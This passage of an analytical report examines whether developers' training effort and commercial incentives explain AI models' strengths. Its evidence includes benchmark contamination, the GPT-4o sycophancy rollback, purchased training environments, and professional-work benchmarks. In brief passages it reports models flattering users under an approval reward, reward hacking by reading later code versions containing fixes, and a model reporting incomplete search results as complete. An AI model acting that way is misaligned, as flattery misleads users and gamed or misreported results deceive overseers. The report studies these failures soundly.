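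Haimes and colleagues tested 20 then-current models and found TruthfulQA scores inflated by as much as 16 percentage points. They concluded that developers will game evaluations without oversight. The inflation doesn't show intent, though, because TruthfulQA was on the web and a developer could have collected it by accident. It also doesn't seem to rise with memorisation of the benchmark's wording. In three models that other researchers had tested for exact recall, inflation was 13.1 points where recall was 10%, and 8.5 points where recall was 15%. Three models are too few to be sure, but other forms of targeting could have contributed to the inflation.

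### The rise and fall of SWE-bench

SWE-bench, released in 2023, was meant to test models on real programming work. Each task comes from a bug report or feature request on one of 12 public Python projects. The model receives the report or request and the code from before the fix, and it succeeds if its change passes tests it can't see. Some of those tests rejected correct solutions, so OpenAI had experienced programmers review 1,699 tasks, three to a task, and in August 2024 published the 500 best as SWE-bench Verified. AI developers soon reported scores on it at nearly every major launch.

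By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4%. In 35.5% the tests were too narrow. For example, one set of tests imported a function called "get_annotation", a name not given in the task, so a correct fix that used another name failed. In 18.8% the tests checked for features that the task did not specify.

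OpenAI found flaws in about 82 of the 500 tasks, so at least 16% are flawed. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark independently, cites an earlier estimate of 5–10% on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. If all the tasks outside OpenAI's audit were sound, a model that solved every sound task and no flawed ones would score 83.6%, so the leading models were already close to the highest score they could reach honestly.

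Some models had evidently memorized material from particular benchmark tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered nearly impossible, which added 6.2 percentage points to its score. In one, the tests required a parameter that the task didn't explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning shows it recalling the parameter from a later version of the software. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question models from three companies about the tasks. GPT-5.2 reproduced an exact fix from a short hint, Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash recited a task and its solution when given only the task's number.

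All three models had seen at least some of the answers. This could have happened without targeting, because the projects are public and developers train on such code anyway. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark. It had good evidence that memory helped with certain tasks, but it did not estimate how much of the rise from 74.9% to 80.9% came from memory.

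OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks and showed fewer signs of contamination. No model could recite a complete fix from it. Yet the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a second audit, in which AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 tasks broken and human engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken overall.

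These figures imply that the top model passed at least 56 to 105 broken tasks, because its score of 80.3% is 587 tasks and only 482 to 531 were sound. Some tasks were broken because their tests let incomplete fixes through. Reviewers named this as the main fault in 69 tasks and the agents in 30, which is too few to account for all the passes on broken tasks. On the others, the model must have met a requirement that the task didn't state or stated misleadingly. It may have guessed the requirement from the habits of the project's programmers, or it may have seen the solution.

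*Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, a paper by the non-profit Center for AI Safety, reports that the organisation reproduced OpenAI's results for GPT-5.4 with its own set-up. This suggests that OpenAI reported its results honestly, but rerunning the same tasks will also reproduce any inflation they cause in the scores. The large rise in SWE-bench Pro scores probably reflects some improvement in programming, but it is impossible to tell how much from this benchmark. Even a solution that legitimately passes may not be code that a project would accept.

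### Whether the skills hold up on fresh questions

Targeting a benchmark can be good. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, notes that benchmarks show researchers which problems remain unsolved. For example, SWE-bench drew attention to fixing bugs in large programs, which people want models to do. A developer who responded by teaching that skill broadly would have done what the benchmark's designers hoped.

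Competition mathematics provides the best evidence that targeting can produce real skill. The International Mathematical Olympiad sets new problems every year, so models couldn't have memorised the 2025 paper before they achieved gold-medal scores on it. Their training had certainly covered the format, but human contestants also spend most of their preparation practising proofs. Results from smaller projects are more mixed. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* reports that some of their models improved on one year's AIME but not clearly on the next.

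*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar and Reuel, 2026) makes a broader comparison. It examined 60 benchmarks for saturation, the point at which the top models score near the maximum and the differences between them are no larger than the measurement error. It rated 29 of them as highly or very highly saturated, and benchmarks with private questions were about as saturated as public ones. This modestly supports the defence, because private benchmarks should have lasted longer if leaked answers were the main reason for rising scores. It doesn't rule out other kinds of targeting, since developers who know what a private test is like can generate similar questions without seeing it. The study also compared whole benchmarks; comparing one model's scores on matched public and private questions would be a stricter test.

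The models trained on test-like data did badly on Factory-GSM, which comes closer to that test. The held-out evidence suggests that heavily trained skills such as competition mathematics are real, but that a benchmark score can overstate them by several points, and by more than ten in the worst cases. Overstatement of this size may well explain a three-point lead on a popular benchmark, but it is unlikely to explain a 40-point gap between two kinds of task.

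Kearns suggests borrowing a method from the social sciences and estimating a skill from many benchmarks instead of one, so that their errors average out. This works for unrelated errors, such as mislabelled answers, but less well against targeting, because targeting raises scores on all the popular mathematics benchmarks.

Inflation also biases tests of the selection account, because it is greatest on the tasks developers target and small or absent on neglected ones. Comparing ordinary benchmark scores will therefore exaggerate the link between training effort and skill, even if the link is real. A fair comparison needs fresh questions for the targeted tasks.

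## How commercial value directs training effort

Developers may train a model for a task because customers want it, as well as to raise benchmark scores. Commercial value can affect what a model is good at in at least four ways. A company chooses which products to build, and each product needs some skills more than others. It assigns staff to those products, mostly to programming if Karpathy is right about the laboratories. It buys expert data and practice environments for work that customers will pay for. It can also collect users' reactions and use them as a reward in training.

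How a company charges for its models also affects what it trains them to do. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in mid-2026 that 75% to 85% of Anthropic's recurring revenue came from customers who pay by the amount they use, according to 许 in *SemiAnalysis：Anthropic三季度利润将突破10亿美元*. OpenAI earned more than 65% of its revenue from subscriptions in the first quarter of 2026. A company that charges by use earns more from the same customer if its model can take on longer jobs, as programming agents do. A subscriber pays the same fee however long the jobs are, so a company that relies on subscriptions has more reason to make its product pleasant enough that customers keep it.

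### Stated priorities and measured results

Developers seldom say which skills they gave less priority in training, but Anthropic did so in February 2025. It wrote in *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* (2025) that it had optimised "somewhat less" for competition problems in mathematics and computer science, and had shifted its focus to "real-world tasks that better reflect how businesses actually use LLMs". On the same day it released a preview of Claude Code, a tool that lets programmers hand over work to the model. One aim of the preview was to learn how developers use Claude for coding and improve later models accordingly, so the product was a source of information for training as well as income.

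Epoch AI's scores allow a rough check of whether the model turned out as Anthropic described. The last column is Epoch's overall index, which combines many benchmarks.

| Model | Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | Overall index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 version | 8% | 55% | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58% | 79% | 141 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 73% | 77% | 141 |
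| DeepSeek-R1 | 53% | 69% | 139 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1 have the same overall score, but Claude scores 15 points lower in competition mathematics, as one would expect if Anthropic had put less effort into that subject. Yet Claude also scores 50 points higher than its predecessor in competition mathematics, so either Anthropic still trained it heavily on mathematics or training on other reasoning tasks improved its mathematics too. The 15-point gap is only modest support for the selection account because the models come from different companies and differ in many other ways.

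Anthropic's announcement describes an intention and Epoch's scores measure an outcome, but Anthropic gave no figures for what it spent on either kind of task, so the spending that should connect them is unknown. Altman also gave no spending figures when he said OpenAI had neglected GPT-5.2's prose, but his remark is more believable than most statements of priorities because he was explaining a failure, not advertising a product.

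### How much revenue and use comes from coding

Anthropic's revenue grew 45% from the previous quarter to $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Wheatley, 2026, *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B*). That total does not show how much customers paid for coding.

Claude Code's sales reached an annual rate of $1 billion within six months of release and $2.5 billion by February 2026, according to Ghaffary in *Surprise coding breakthrough that made Anthropic into an AI juggernaut*. SemiAnalysis put Anthropic's total annual rate at $9 billion at the end of 2025, with another $3 billion added in January. On those figures, Claude Code brought in about a fifth of the company's revenue. Coding as a whole probably brought in more, since other companies also build programming tools on Claude. The estimate is out of date, because Anthropic's annual rate had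 passed $60 billion by the summer. SemiAnalysis attributed much of that growth to Claude Code and estimated that the tool produced over 7% of code changes submitted to GitHub, the largest site for sharing code.

Usage data show the same pattern, at least for Claude. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026) reports that the most frequent work activities in Anthropic's January 2026 data were modifying software to improve its performance and tutoring students. But usage depends on the product. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) classified about 789,000 public conversations from WildChat, which were collected through free chat services, and found that arts occupations carried the most weight, whereas computing came first in Anthropic's data from early 2025. A company that sells a good coding tool attracts programmers,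 so its data on what customers want partly reflect what it has already chosen to build.

Low usage is also weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. Wan's team had a language model simulate workers using a chatbot and estimated how much time they would save on each task. Actual use of Claude was low for 79% of the tasks with substantial predicted savings. The simulation could overstate the savings, but privacy rules and companies' closed internal systems can also keep people from using a model for work it does well.

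### User approval as a reward

A company can also train a model directly on what its users like. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that reinforcement learning for ChatGPT combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The weights given to these signals shape how the model behaves. In an update to GPT-4o that reached all users on 25 April 2025, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It withdrew the update within days.

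The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April. The company thinks this signal and other changes together weakened its main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

Changing the weights given to different rewards can change which answers training favours. In an invented example, a user describes a bad business plan. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main reward has a weight of 0.8 and approval 0.2, the frank answer earns 0.74 in total and the flattering one 0.66, so training favours frankness. With equal weights, the frank answer earns 0.65 and the flattering one 0.75, so training favours flattery.

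OpenAI's checks before release did not catch the problem, partly because they relied on the same kind of evidence. The company had tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their ratings, their preferences between answers and how much they used the model. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' response, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

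User approval has commercial value because a company wants people to keep using its product. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought that including thumbs-up data at all was risky. But OpenAI still considers the signal useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

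The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI offered only an early assessment of the causes, so it is unclear from this episode how much harm the ratings did by themselves. Still, the episode is a reason to state the selection account more carefully, because a reward that developers choose can also produce behaviour they never wanted.

### Whether effort follows wages

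If money determines where developers put their effort, they should concentrate on the work employers pay most for. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya et al., 2026) compared benchmarks for AI agents with official figures on employment and median pay. The team sampled 10,288 of the 72,342 tasks in 43 benchmarks and used GPT-5 to match each one to kinds of work in O*NET, the US government's catalogue of occupations. Human annotators agreed with about 90% of the matches.

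The benchmarks were overwhelmingly about computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of US employment by the team's count. Wan's team, citing the same research, puts these fields at 39.7% of benchmark effort and 3.5% of jobs. The two papers evidently count jobs differently, but the mismatch between benchmarks and employment is large either way. Management is highly paid and 88% of its tasks are digital, yet it accounts for 1.4% of the benchmark examples. Legal work is 70% digital and accounts for 0.3% of examples.

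Wang and colleagues conclude that "methodological convenience" explains the pattern better than economic value does. Researchers favour work they can describe in a short instruction and check automatically. This supports the selection account's premise about checking but counts against its premise about money, at least for benchmark writers.

Familiarity could explain the pattern just as well, since AI researchers write programs every day and seldom draft contracts. Programming is also easy to check, so the study can't separate the two causes. Bookkeeping would be a better test, because a program can check whether accounts balance but few AI researchers keep accounts.

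Many benchmarks come from universities, which don't need to sell products to managers. The study also took about 300 tasks each from most of the large benchmarks, so it gives an obscure shopping test as much weight as SWE-bench, which is far more influential. Its results reflect which benchmarks researchers have made available, and companies may spend their training budgets quite differently.

OpenAI has built at least one benchmark, GDPval, around wages. According to Wan and colleagues, OpenAI took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP and selected the knowledge occupations within them with the largest total pay, 44 in all. Wan's team estimates that the questions cost more than $500,000 to produce, so OpenAI was willing to pay for a test that covers valuable work and has no simple automatic check.

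Start-ups provide another test, because they need customers. In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) asked 1,500 workers in 104 occupations which of their tasks they would like AI to take over. They then used a language model to match those tasks to companies backed by Y Combinator, a large investor in start-ups. The companies clustered in software development and business analysis, and 41% of the matches were to tasks that workers had relatively little desire to automate. The ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation made up only 1.26% of Claude chatbot use in the winter of 2024–25. However, employers decide what to buy, so a start-up can ignore workers' wishes and still build what its customers will pay for.

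Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *JobBench*, studied 35 occupations that combine a strong wish for automation with large total wages. Start-ups gave more attention to customer service and financial management than research papers did, while the share of attention given to computer scientists' work was 20.5 percentage points higher in the papers. This suggests that companies follow the market more than academics do.

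Li's team also tested whether AI agents were better at the occupations that received more attention. The agents tended to do worse at them, with a correlation of −0.15 for attention from papers and −0.34 for attention from start-ups. With only 35 occupations, the correlation for papers could easily be due to chance, and the one for start-ups is borderline. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 39.2% on computing and mathematical jobs, compared with 45.9% overall and 64.2% in the arts.

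A simple version of the selection account predicts a positive correlation between effort and performance, with models doing best in computing, which has had the most effort. But tasks may be harder in some occupations than in others, and most start-ups build on other companies' models without training their own. Researchers may also choose occupations because models do badly at them, in which case a negative correlation is weak evidence of how well models do once a developer trains them for the work.

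Models can also do well at work that agent benchmarks don't cover. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) reports scores of about 0.84 to 0.95 out of 1 for leading models on business cases related to jobs such as chief executive, actuary and financial analyst. Analysing a written case is easier than running a company, but these scores would be surprising if models were good only at work that agent benchmarks cover. Developers may have trained for business analysis without publishing a test of it, or general reasoning may transfer to it.

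### Languages with few paying customers

These studies all concern work in the United States, so they can't show whether developers neglect languages that bring in little money. Commercial neglect and scarce data could both explain why models generally do worse in such languages. A community that can't afford many subscriptions often also publishes little text online, leaving models few examples to learn from in pretraining.

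Comparing a language that has little text with one that brings in little money would help separate the effects of the two. Icelandic has few speakers and so little text, but its speakers can afford to pay. A language with hundreds of times as many speakers in a poor region may have more text but bring in less money. If models did better in Icelandic, scarce text couldn't be the main reason for the gap between the two languages. Mathematics problems would make a good test because the same answer key works in every language. If a model solves a problem in English but fails it in translation, the cause can't be the mathematics or the difficulty of checking the answer.

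Developers can also address scarce data by paying speakers to write, translate or record material, though this costs more per customer when there are few customers. Reinforcement learning can't replace that material if the model hardly ever produces a good answer to reward. Scarce data therefore probably explains much of the initial weakness, while commercial priorities influence whether anyone pays to correct it.

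### Whether success came before priority

One objection is that companies may invest in coding because models were already good at it, and Claude Code's history supports this. Ghaffary reports that the tool began as a side project by Boris Cherny, who worked in an experimental division of Anthropic. So many of the company's engineers started using it that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked Cherny whether he was forcing them to. Anthropic's push into health care, finance and law followed the tool's success. Kate Jensen, the company's head for the Americas, said code "happened to be the first" area in which models were changing work.

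Anthropic didn't foresee how well the product would sell, but that doesn't show that the underlying skill arose without targeting. Anthropic had already shifted its training towards business tasks by the time the product was publicly released, and it claimed that its Sonnet models had been developers' favourite since June 2024. Programmers also adopt new technology quickly, so early sales may be due as much to their eagerness as to the model's capability.

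Commercial value and model ability probably reinforce each other. A model that is fairly good at coding attracts paying programmers, their payments and feedback make further training worthwhile, and the model improves again. In that case, commercial value can explain why coding pulled further ahead, but its initial lead would need another explanation, such as the large amount of public code or the ease of running tests.

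Health care, finance and law are a better test of commercial priority, because Anthropic announced its push into them before it had a success there comparable to Claude Code. If its models now improve faster in those fields than in equally difficult fields that it doesn't sell to, then Anthropic isn't directing effort only to fields where it has already succeeded. Researchers would have to choose the comparison fields in advance and test the models on new questions.

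## Buying expert data and training environments

Most of the tasks needed to train a model to do well at law or finance don't exist until somebody makes them, so developers pay outside companies to produce them. At the start of 2026, the SemiAnalysis report *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) counted more than 35 new companies selling simulated workplaces in which models practise.

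### What developers buy

Developers buy four main products. The table shows what a banker would supply if a developer wanted its model to write better loan memos.

| Product | What the banker supplies | How training uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Finished memos, perhaps with the working | The model imitates them |
| Preference judgements | A choice between two memos by the model | A reward model learns to predict such choices |
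| Rubrics | Criteria that a good memo has to meet | Another model grades memos against the criteria |
| RL environments | A borrower's files, a task and a way to grade it, inside copied office software | The model practises the whole job by reinforcement learning |

Brendan Foody runs Mercor, one of the largest sellers. In a mid-2026 Sequoia Capital talk, *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, he said the market began around 2020 with low-skilled crowds who wrote demonstrations and chose between answers. By 2024, he said, buyers were turning to lawyers, doctors and bankers, and copied software became important in 2025. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at start-ups and AI laboratories for Epoch AI's newsletter in early 2026, reported that developers use environments mainly for reinforcement learning. Some developers also save the model's successful attempts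 as demonstrations, especially where it is hard to build a reliable grader.

### One office environment from start to finish

Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026), in *APEX-Agents*, explain how Mercor built 33 simulated offices for a benchmark. Mercor also uses this kind of office for training, and the work goes roughly like this:

1. Experts invent a project based on their own careers and act it out for five to ten days. They play partners, analysts and the customer, send each other emails, and produce the spreadsheets and slides that the project needs. The average office ends up with 166 files.
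2. Engineers put the files into simplified office software. Most of the offices have nine applications, including mail, chat, a calendar and spreadsheets, with 63 tools that a model can call. There is no web access, so a model can't look up the answer.
3. An expert writes a task. One asks for a company's price-to-earnings ratio to two decimal places. The model has to find the share price in a valuation spreadsheet and the earnings per share in a separate set of accounts, then divide one by the other.
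4. The expert writes a rubric and a correct answer. Rubrics have about four criteria on average, and a judge model marks each one as met or not. On 747 criteria that experts had also marked, the judge was right 98.5% of the time.
5. Other experts try a sample of the tasks from scratch. They attempted 96 of the 480, and Mercor found minor faults in about 10% of these.
6. The builders run models on the task to set its difficulty. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. If every attempt fails, the task may be impossible. Once the pass rate reaches about 70%, a developer might replace the task with a harder one.
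7. The builders look for reward hacking. Foody said that Mercor runs the model ten times, scores every attempt, and has people and software check whether high scores went to good work. In coding environments, models have cheated by reading later versions of the program that already contained the fix.

An environment can train habits that a written question can't. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated computer-parts shop built by Surge AI, a competitor of Mercor. One task was to find all of a product's orders in November. The shop's search tool returns at most ten results at a time, and GPT-5.2 received exactly ten, going back only to 18 November. It reported these as the full list. An office worker would probably have guessed that there were more results, and a model can learn to check for them if its reward depends on the missing orders.

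### Domains, prices and bottlenecks

Barber and Denain's interviewees said that mathematics and coding environments came first and are still the most plentiful. One thought that mathematics might now be shrinking, and another said that mathematics tasks are easy to make but don't transfer as well to other skills. The big growth was in office work, such as filing expense reports, making pivot tables and updating customer records. A founder said that "labs index very heavily on what's valuable and what is quantifiable", and that office work is both. This is almost exactly the selection account's premise about how developers choose, though the founder sells to them.

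Most contracts are confidential, so the known prices rest largely on unnamed people and on sellers.

| Purchase | Reported price | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of a website | About $20,000 | SemiAnalysis, without naming a source |
| Detailed copy of a product like Slack | About $300,000 | One unnamed interviewee |
| One task | Usually $200–$2,000, rarely $20,000 | Several unnamed interviewees |
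| One task from Mercor | $50–$10,000 | Mercor's chief executive |
| Exclusive use | Four to five times the ordinary price | Two unnamed founders |

Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI bought hundreds of copies of websites to develop ChatGPT Agent, which operates websites for its users. At about $20,000 each, even 300 copies would have cost only about $6 million. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that OpenAI also paid former investment bankers to build financial models for training. The largest reported figure is more than $1 billion, which Anthropic had discussed spending on environments over the following year, according to a September 2025 report in The Information cited by Barber and Denain. Anthropic may not have spent that much, and the sum would still be small compared with the roughly $19 billion that OpenAI was expected to spend on computing for research and development in 2026.

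Foody's more recent figures are much larger. He said that Mercor's experts worked 2.5 million hours in the second quarter of 2026 and that some leading labs might buy 50,000 tasks a month. He also mentioned a price of $2,000 for a legal task. At that price, one such lab would spend $1.2 billion a year, and two would spend more than Mercor's annualized revenue, which his interviewer put at about $2 billion. So either most of these tasks cost much less than $2,000, or few customers buy that many.

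Paying for expert data and training environments doesn't guarantee their quality. A founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts is fairly easy but managing them and checking their work is hard. Contractors may secretly use a language model to do the work. One laboratory researcher complained that many copied websites were too buggy to be useful.

### Handmade and generated tasks

Developers could avoid much of this trouble by having software generate the tasks. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), whose company Mechanize sells handmade tasks, argue in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* that this would be a false economy. They estimated that a model would soon make 64 attempts at each task, using about 500,000 tokens per attempt. At $15 per million tokens, that comes to $480 per task in one training run, or $2,400 if the task is reused in five runs. They think it would make little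 sense to spend that much on computing for a $100 task if a better task would teach the model more.

The argument depends heavily on the cost of computing. Suppose a handmade task costs $2,000 and a generated one costs $20. With $2,400 of computing for each, the totals are $4,400 and $2,420, so the handmade task is worth buying if the model learns at least 1.8 times as much from it. But Foody described a training run that used about $500,000 of computing on 1,800 tasks, or roughly $280 per task. At that rate, the totals are $2,280 and $300, and the model has to learn 7.6 times as much from the handmade task. Erdil and colleagues also valued computing at the price customers pay for tokens, reasoning that a developer could have sold the computing power instead. The cost would be lower for a developer with idle chips.

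It is unclear whether handmade tasks teach models much more than generated ones, and some generated tasks have worked well. *Rufus-Air* (2026) trained an open model on about 2,000 tasks in generated environments, such as making a playlist in a simulated music service. Its score on the retail part of the customer service test τ²-Bench rose from 74.0% to 83.8%. Mehta and colleagues trained a different model on 1,000 expert-written tasks from their computer-parts shop, and its score on the retail test rose from 68.7% to 76.1%. The handmade tasks were closer to the test in subject but produced a smaller gain. Because the models and training procedures differed, these results don't show which kind of task is better, but they give no sign that generated tasks are much worse.

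Developers can also combine the two approaches. *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-horizon Work Agents* (2026), from Tencent and Fudan University, had experts write outlines of their work, such as how a teacher marks a test and explains the mistakes. Software then found real files to fit each outline, extracted checkable facts from them, and wrote tasks and graders based on those facts. This produced 16,665 tasks in 40 professional fields. The team had AI agents attempt the tasks and trained models to imitate the attempts. In a smaller experiment, they trained models on 1,000 attempts chosen by a program's exact checks, a model's judgement of quality, or both. Models trained on attempts chosen by both methods scored 22.1 on a test of long professional tasks, compared with about 15 for either method alone.

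Foody's main objection to generated tasks concerns the most capable models. He said that a model asked to write criteria for its own mistakes might get half the criteria wrong, which is too much noise for training. He agreed that a weaker model can learn from tasks that a stronger one creates. If he is right, generated tasks can help a company catch up with the leaders, but the leaders still need people to find what their models get wrong. He too sells human work, and the experiments with Tencent's small models don't test his claim.

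### How three benchmarks measure professional work

Researchers need tests of professional work to find out whether this training produces professional skill. OpenAI's GDPval, Mercor's APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index are three of the best known, and scores differ greatly from one test to another.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests models on work such as writing a sales quote or an investigator's report. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks. Other professionals compare a model's work with a human's without being told which is which, and the score is the share of comparisons the model wins or ties. A comparison takes over an hour, and two experts agree only 71% of the time.

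According to *DAYJOB* (2026), the original APEX benchmark has 400 private cases in banking, consulting, law and primary care, and graders mark the answers against experts' rubrics. The second benchmark, APEX-Agents, uses the simulated offices described above. A model passes a task only if it meets every criterion.

The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) consists of 240 real freelance projects. In one, a client wanted a 3D model of her engagement ring with a different stone. People judge whether the AI model's work is at least as good as what the freelancer delivered.

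| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual output | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | A short written answer | Designs, 3D models, video, audio |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
| Best score at launch | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 24.0% (Gemini 3 Flash) | 2.5% (Manus) |
| Best score in February 2026 | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro) | 30% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 4% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
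| Later score | 91.0 on a different scale (Claude Opus 5) | 42.7% (Claude Opus 5) | 21.25% (Claude Opus 5.5) |

The human times and the February scores come from *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026). The later scores for GDPval and APEX-Agents come from the Tencent team, who graded GDPval with rubrics, so their 91.0 isn't comparable with the earlier win rates. APEX-Agents scores also aren't directly comparable when testers use different software versions or let models reason for longer, as *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) points out. The latest Remote Labor Index score is from the Scale Labs leaderboard, where GPT-6 Astra was at 20.83%, a difference of one project out of 240.

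Task length doesn't explain why scores differ so much. APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks but lower scores than GDPval. Within the Remote Labor Index, models did no worse on projects that took people longer, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

Part of the gap comes from scoring rules that pass a task only if every criterion is met. In the first APEX-Agents results, Gemini 3 Flash met 39.5% of the criteria on an average task but passed only 24.0% of the tasks. The effect grows with the number of criteria. In *GDP.xlsx*, Garre, Mehta and Chen (2026) tested models on professional spreadsheets with about 11 criteria per task, and the best model, Gemini 4 Argon, passed 38.3% of attempts. If the criteria were independent, a model could get that result by meeting each one 92% of the time.

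The benchmarks also differ in how their tasks were chosen and how much information the model gets. Experts writing tasks for APEX-Agents could test them on leading models and make them harder, which partly explains the low scores at launch. APEX-Agents also requires the model to find the relevant files among many irrelevant ones, while GDPval and the Remote Labor Index supply only what is needed.

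The Remote Labor Index mostly asks for visual work, which models are generally worse at than writing. The early tests also ran on Linux, where some standard professional software, such as Photoshop, isn't available, and gave models one hour per project. By July 2026, the testers allowed 24 hours and added a second AI agent that criticised the work until it was good enough or the budget ran out. Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8% under these conditions, with a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gave the score as 16.1%, and 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) explained that the model had finished only 218 projects and would have scored 14.6% if it had failed the rest. By any of these figures, the score more than tripled in five months, but better training can't explain all of the increase because the test conditions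 also changed.

The Remote Labor Index also shows why some professional skills are hard to buy. The Center for AI Safety built an automatic judge and adjusted it to match people's verdicts on older AI models' projects. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered a crude 3D model of a bathroom along with a realistic picture from an image generator. To notice the mismatch, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program, which current AI models do badly. If a developer used such a judge as a reward, training would favour convincing pictures over well-made 3D models. So the difficulty account can explain slow progress in design even if developers spend heavily on it.

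### Whether purchases raise professional ability

There is little public evidence that purchased data makes models better at professional work, and the most direct evidence comes from companies that sell the data.

Mehta and colleagues give the most detail. Surge AI trained GLM 4.6, a large open model, on 1,000 tasks from its simulated shop. On 150 tasks kept out of training, the model's pass rate rose from 25.4% to 36.8%. It also improved on tests from other groups. On Toolathlon, which covers work such as grading students' assignments and managing servers, its pass rate rose from 18.8% to 25.6%, and the share of tasks it solved in all three attempts rose from 9.3% to 17.6%. This is reasonable evidence that practice in one simulated workplace can help in others. But Surge AI trained one model once and didn't compare its tasks with simpler or generated ones, so the experiment can't show that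 expert work caused the gains. Toolathlon also mainly tests whether a model can operate software, not whether it has a lawyer's or banker's judgement.

Foody's evidence is closer to professional work but much less complete. He said training GLM 4.7 on 1,800 tasks raised its score in corporate law from 4.7% to 26.6%. The tasks came from the same dataset as the benchmark, and he didn't explain how Mercor kept training and test tasks apart. He also said the training generalised "incredibly well" to GDPval and the original APEX, which don't use simulated offices. That would be the evidence needed, but he gave no figures in the talk.

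The Tencent team, which doesn't sell training data, trained models on its generated tasks and tested them on two outside benchmarks, GDPval and APEX-Agents. The gains depended heavily on the starting model. A base model rose from 45.5 to 73.6 on GDPval and from 0.6% to 9.2% on APEX-Agents, while a model that had already been through post-training rose only from 79.4 to 82.4 and from 12.7% to 16.3%. Much of the base model's gain therefore probably came from general training in how to work as an assistant, which other data could also have provided. The models also learned behavior specific to the software used in their training attempts, and did better on a test run in the same program, whether that was Claude Code or a rival.

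*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) found that reinforcement learning greatly improved agents in the environment they trained in but often made them worse in unfamiliar ones.

Outsiders can only compare what developers of commercial models have reportedly bought with how those models perform. Kourabi and Patel believe that purchased environments played a huge part in the progress of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking. Yet the model passed only 4.0% of the tasks in the first APEX-Agents test. The purchases may have improved it from an even lower level, but they hadn't made it good at this kind of work. They also noted that spending on photography, music and design had picked up by January 2026, before scores on the Remote Labor Index rose sharply. The timing fits the selection account, but the testers also improved their set-up during that period.

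Tests on an organisation's own work are less likely to resemble the data and environments that vendors have sold. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra averaged 65% on the rubrics. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that neither of these newer models met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. These results show that models can do a good deal of unfamiliar professional work, but that heavy spending hasn't yet made them reliable at it.

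If buying tasks were the main cause of models' professional ability, scores might jump in the fields where developers had just bought them. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, found little sign of such jumps in more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers, covering over 6,000 text-based tasks. Models had improved gradually across most kinds of work, which favours the general-capability view. The selection account could still be right if developers were buying tasks in many fields at once, as Foody says they are.

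## Weaknesses that persisted despite heavy effort

If developers' choices were enough to decide where models excel, any weakness should disappear once developers try hard enough to remove it. A weakness that survives years of serious effort therefore counts against the selection account, but only if the effort was real. A fair test case needs four things:

1. A public goal: companies or competition organisers have openly set out to remove the weakness.
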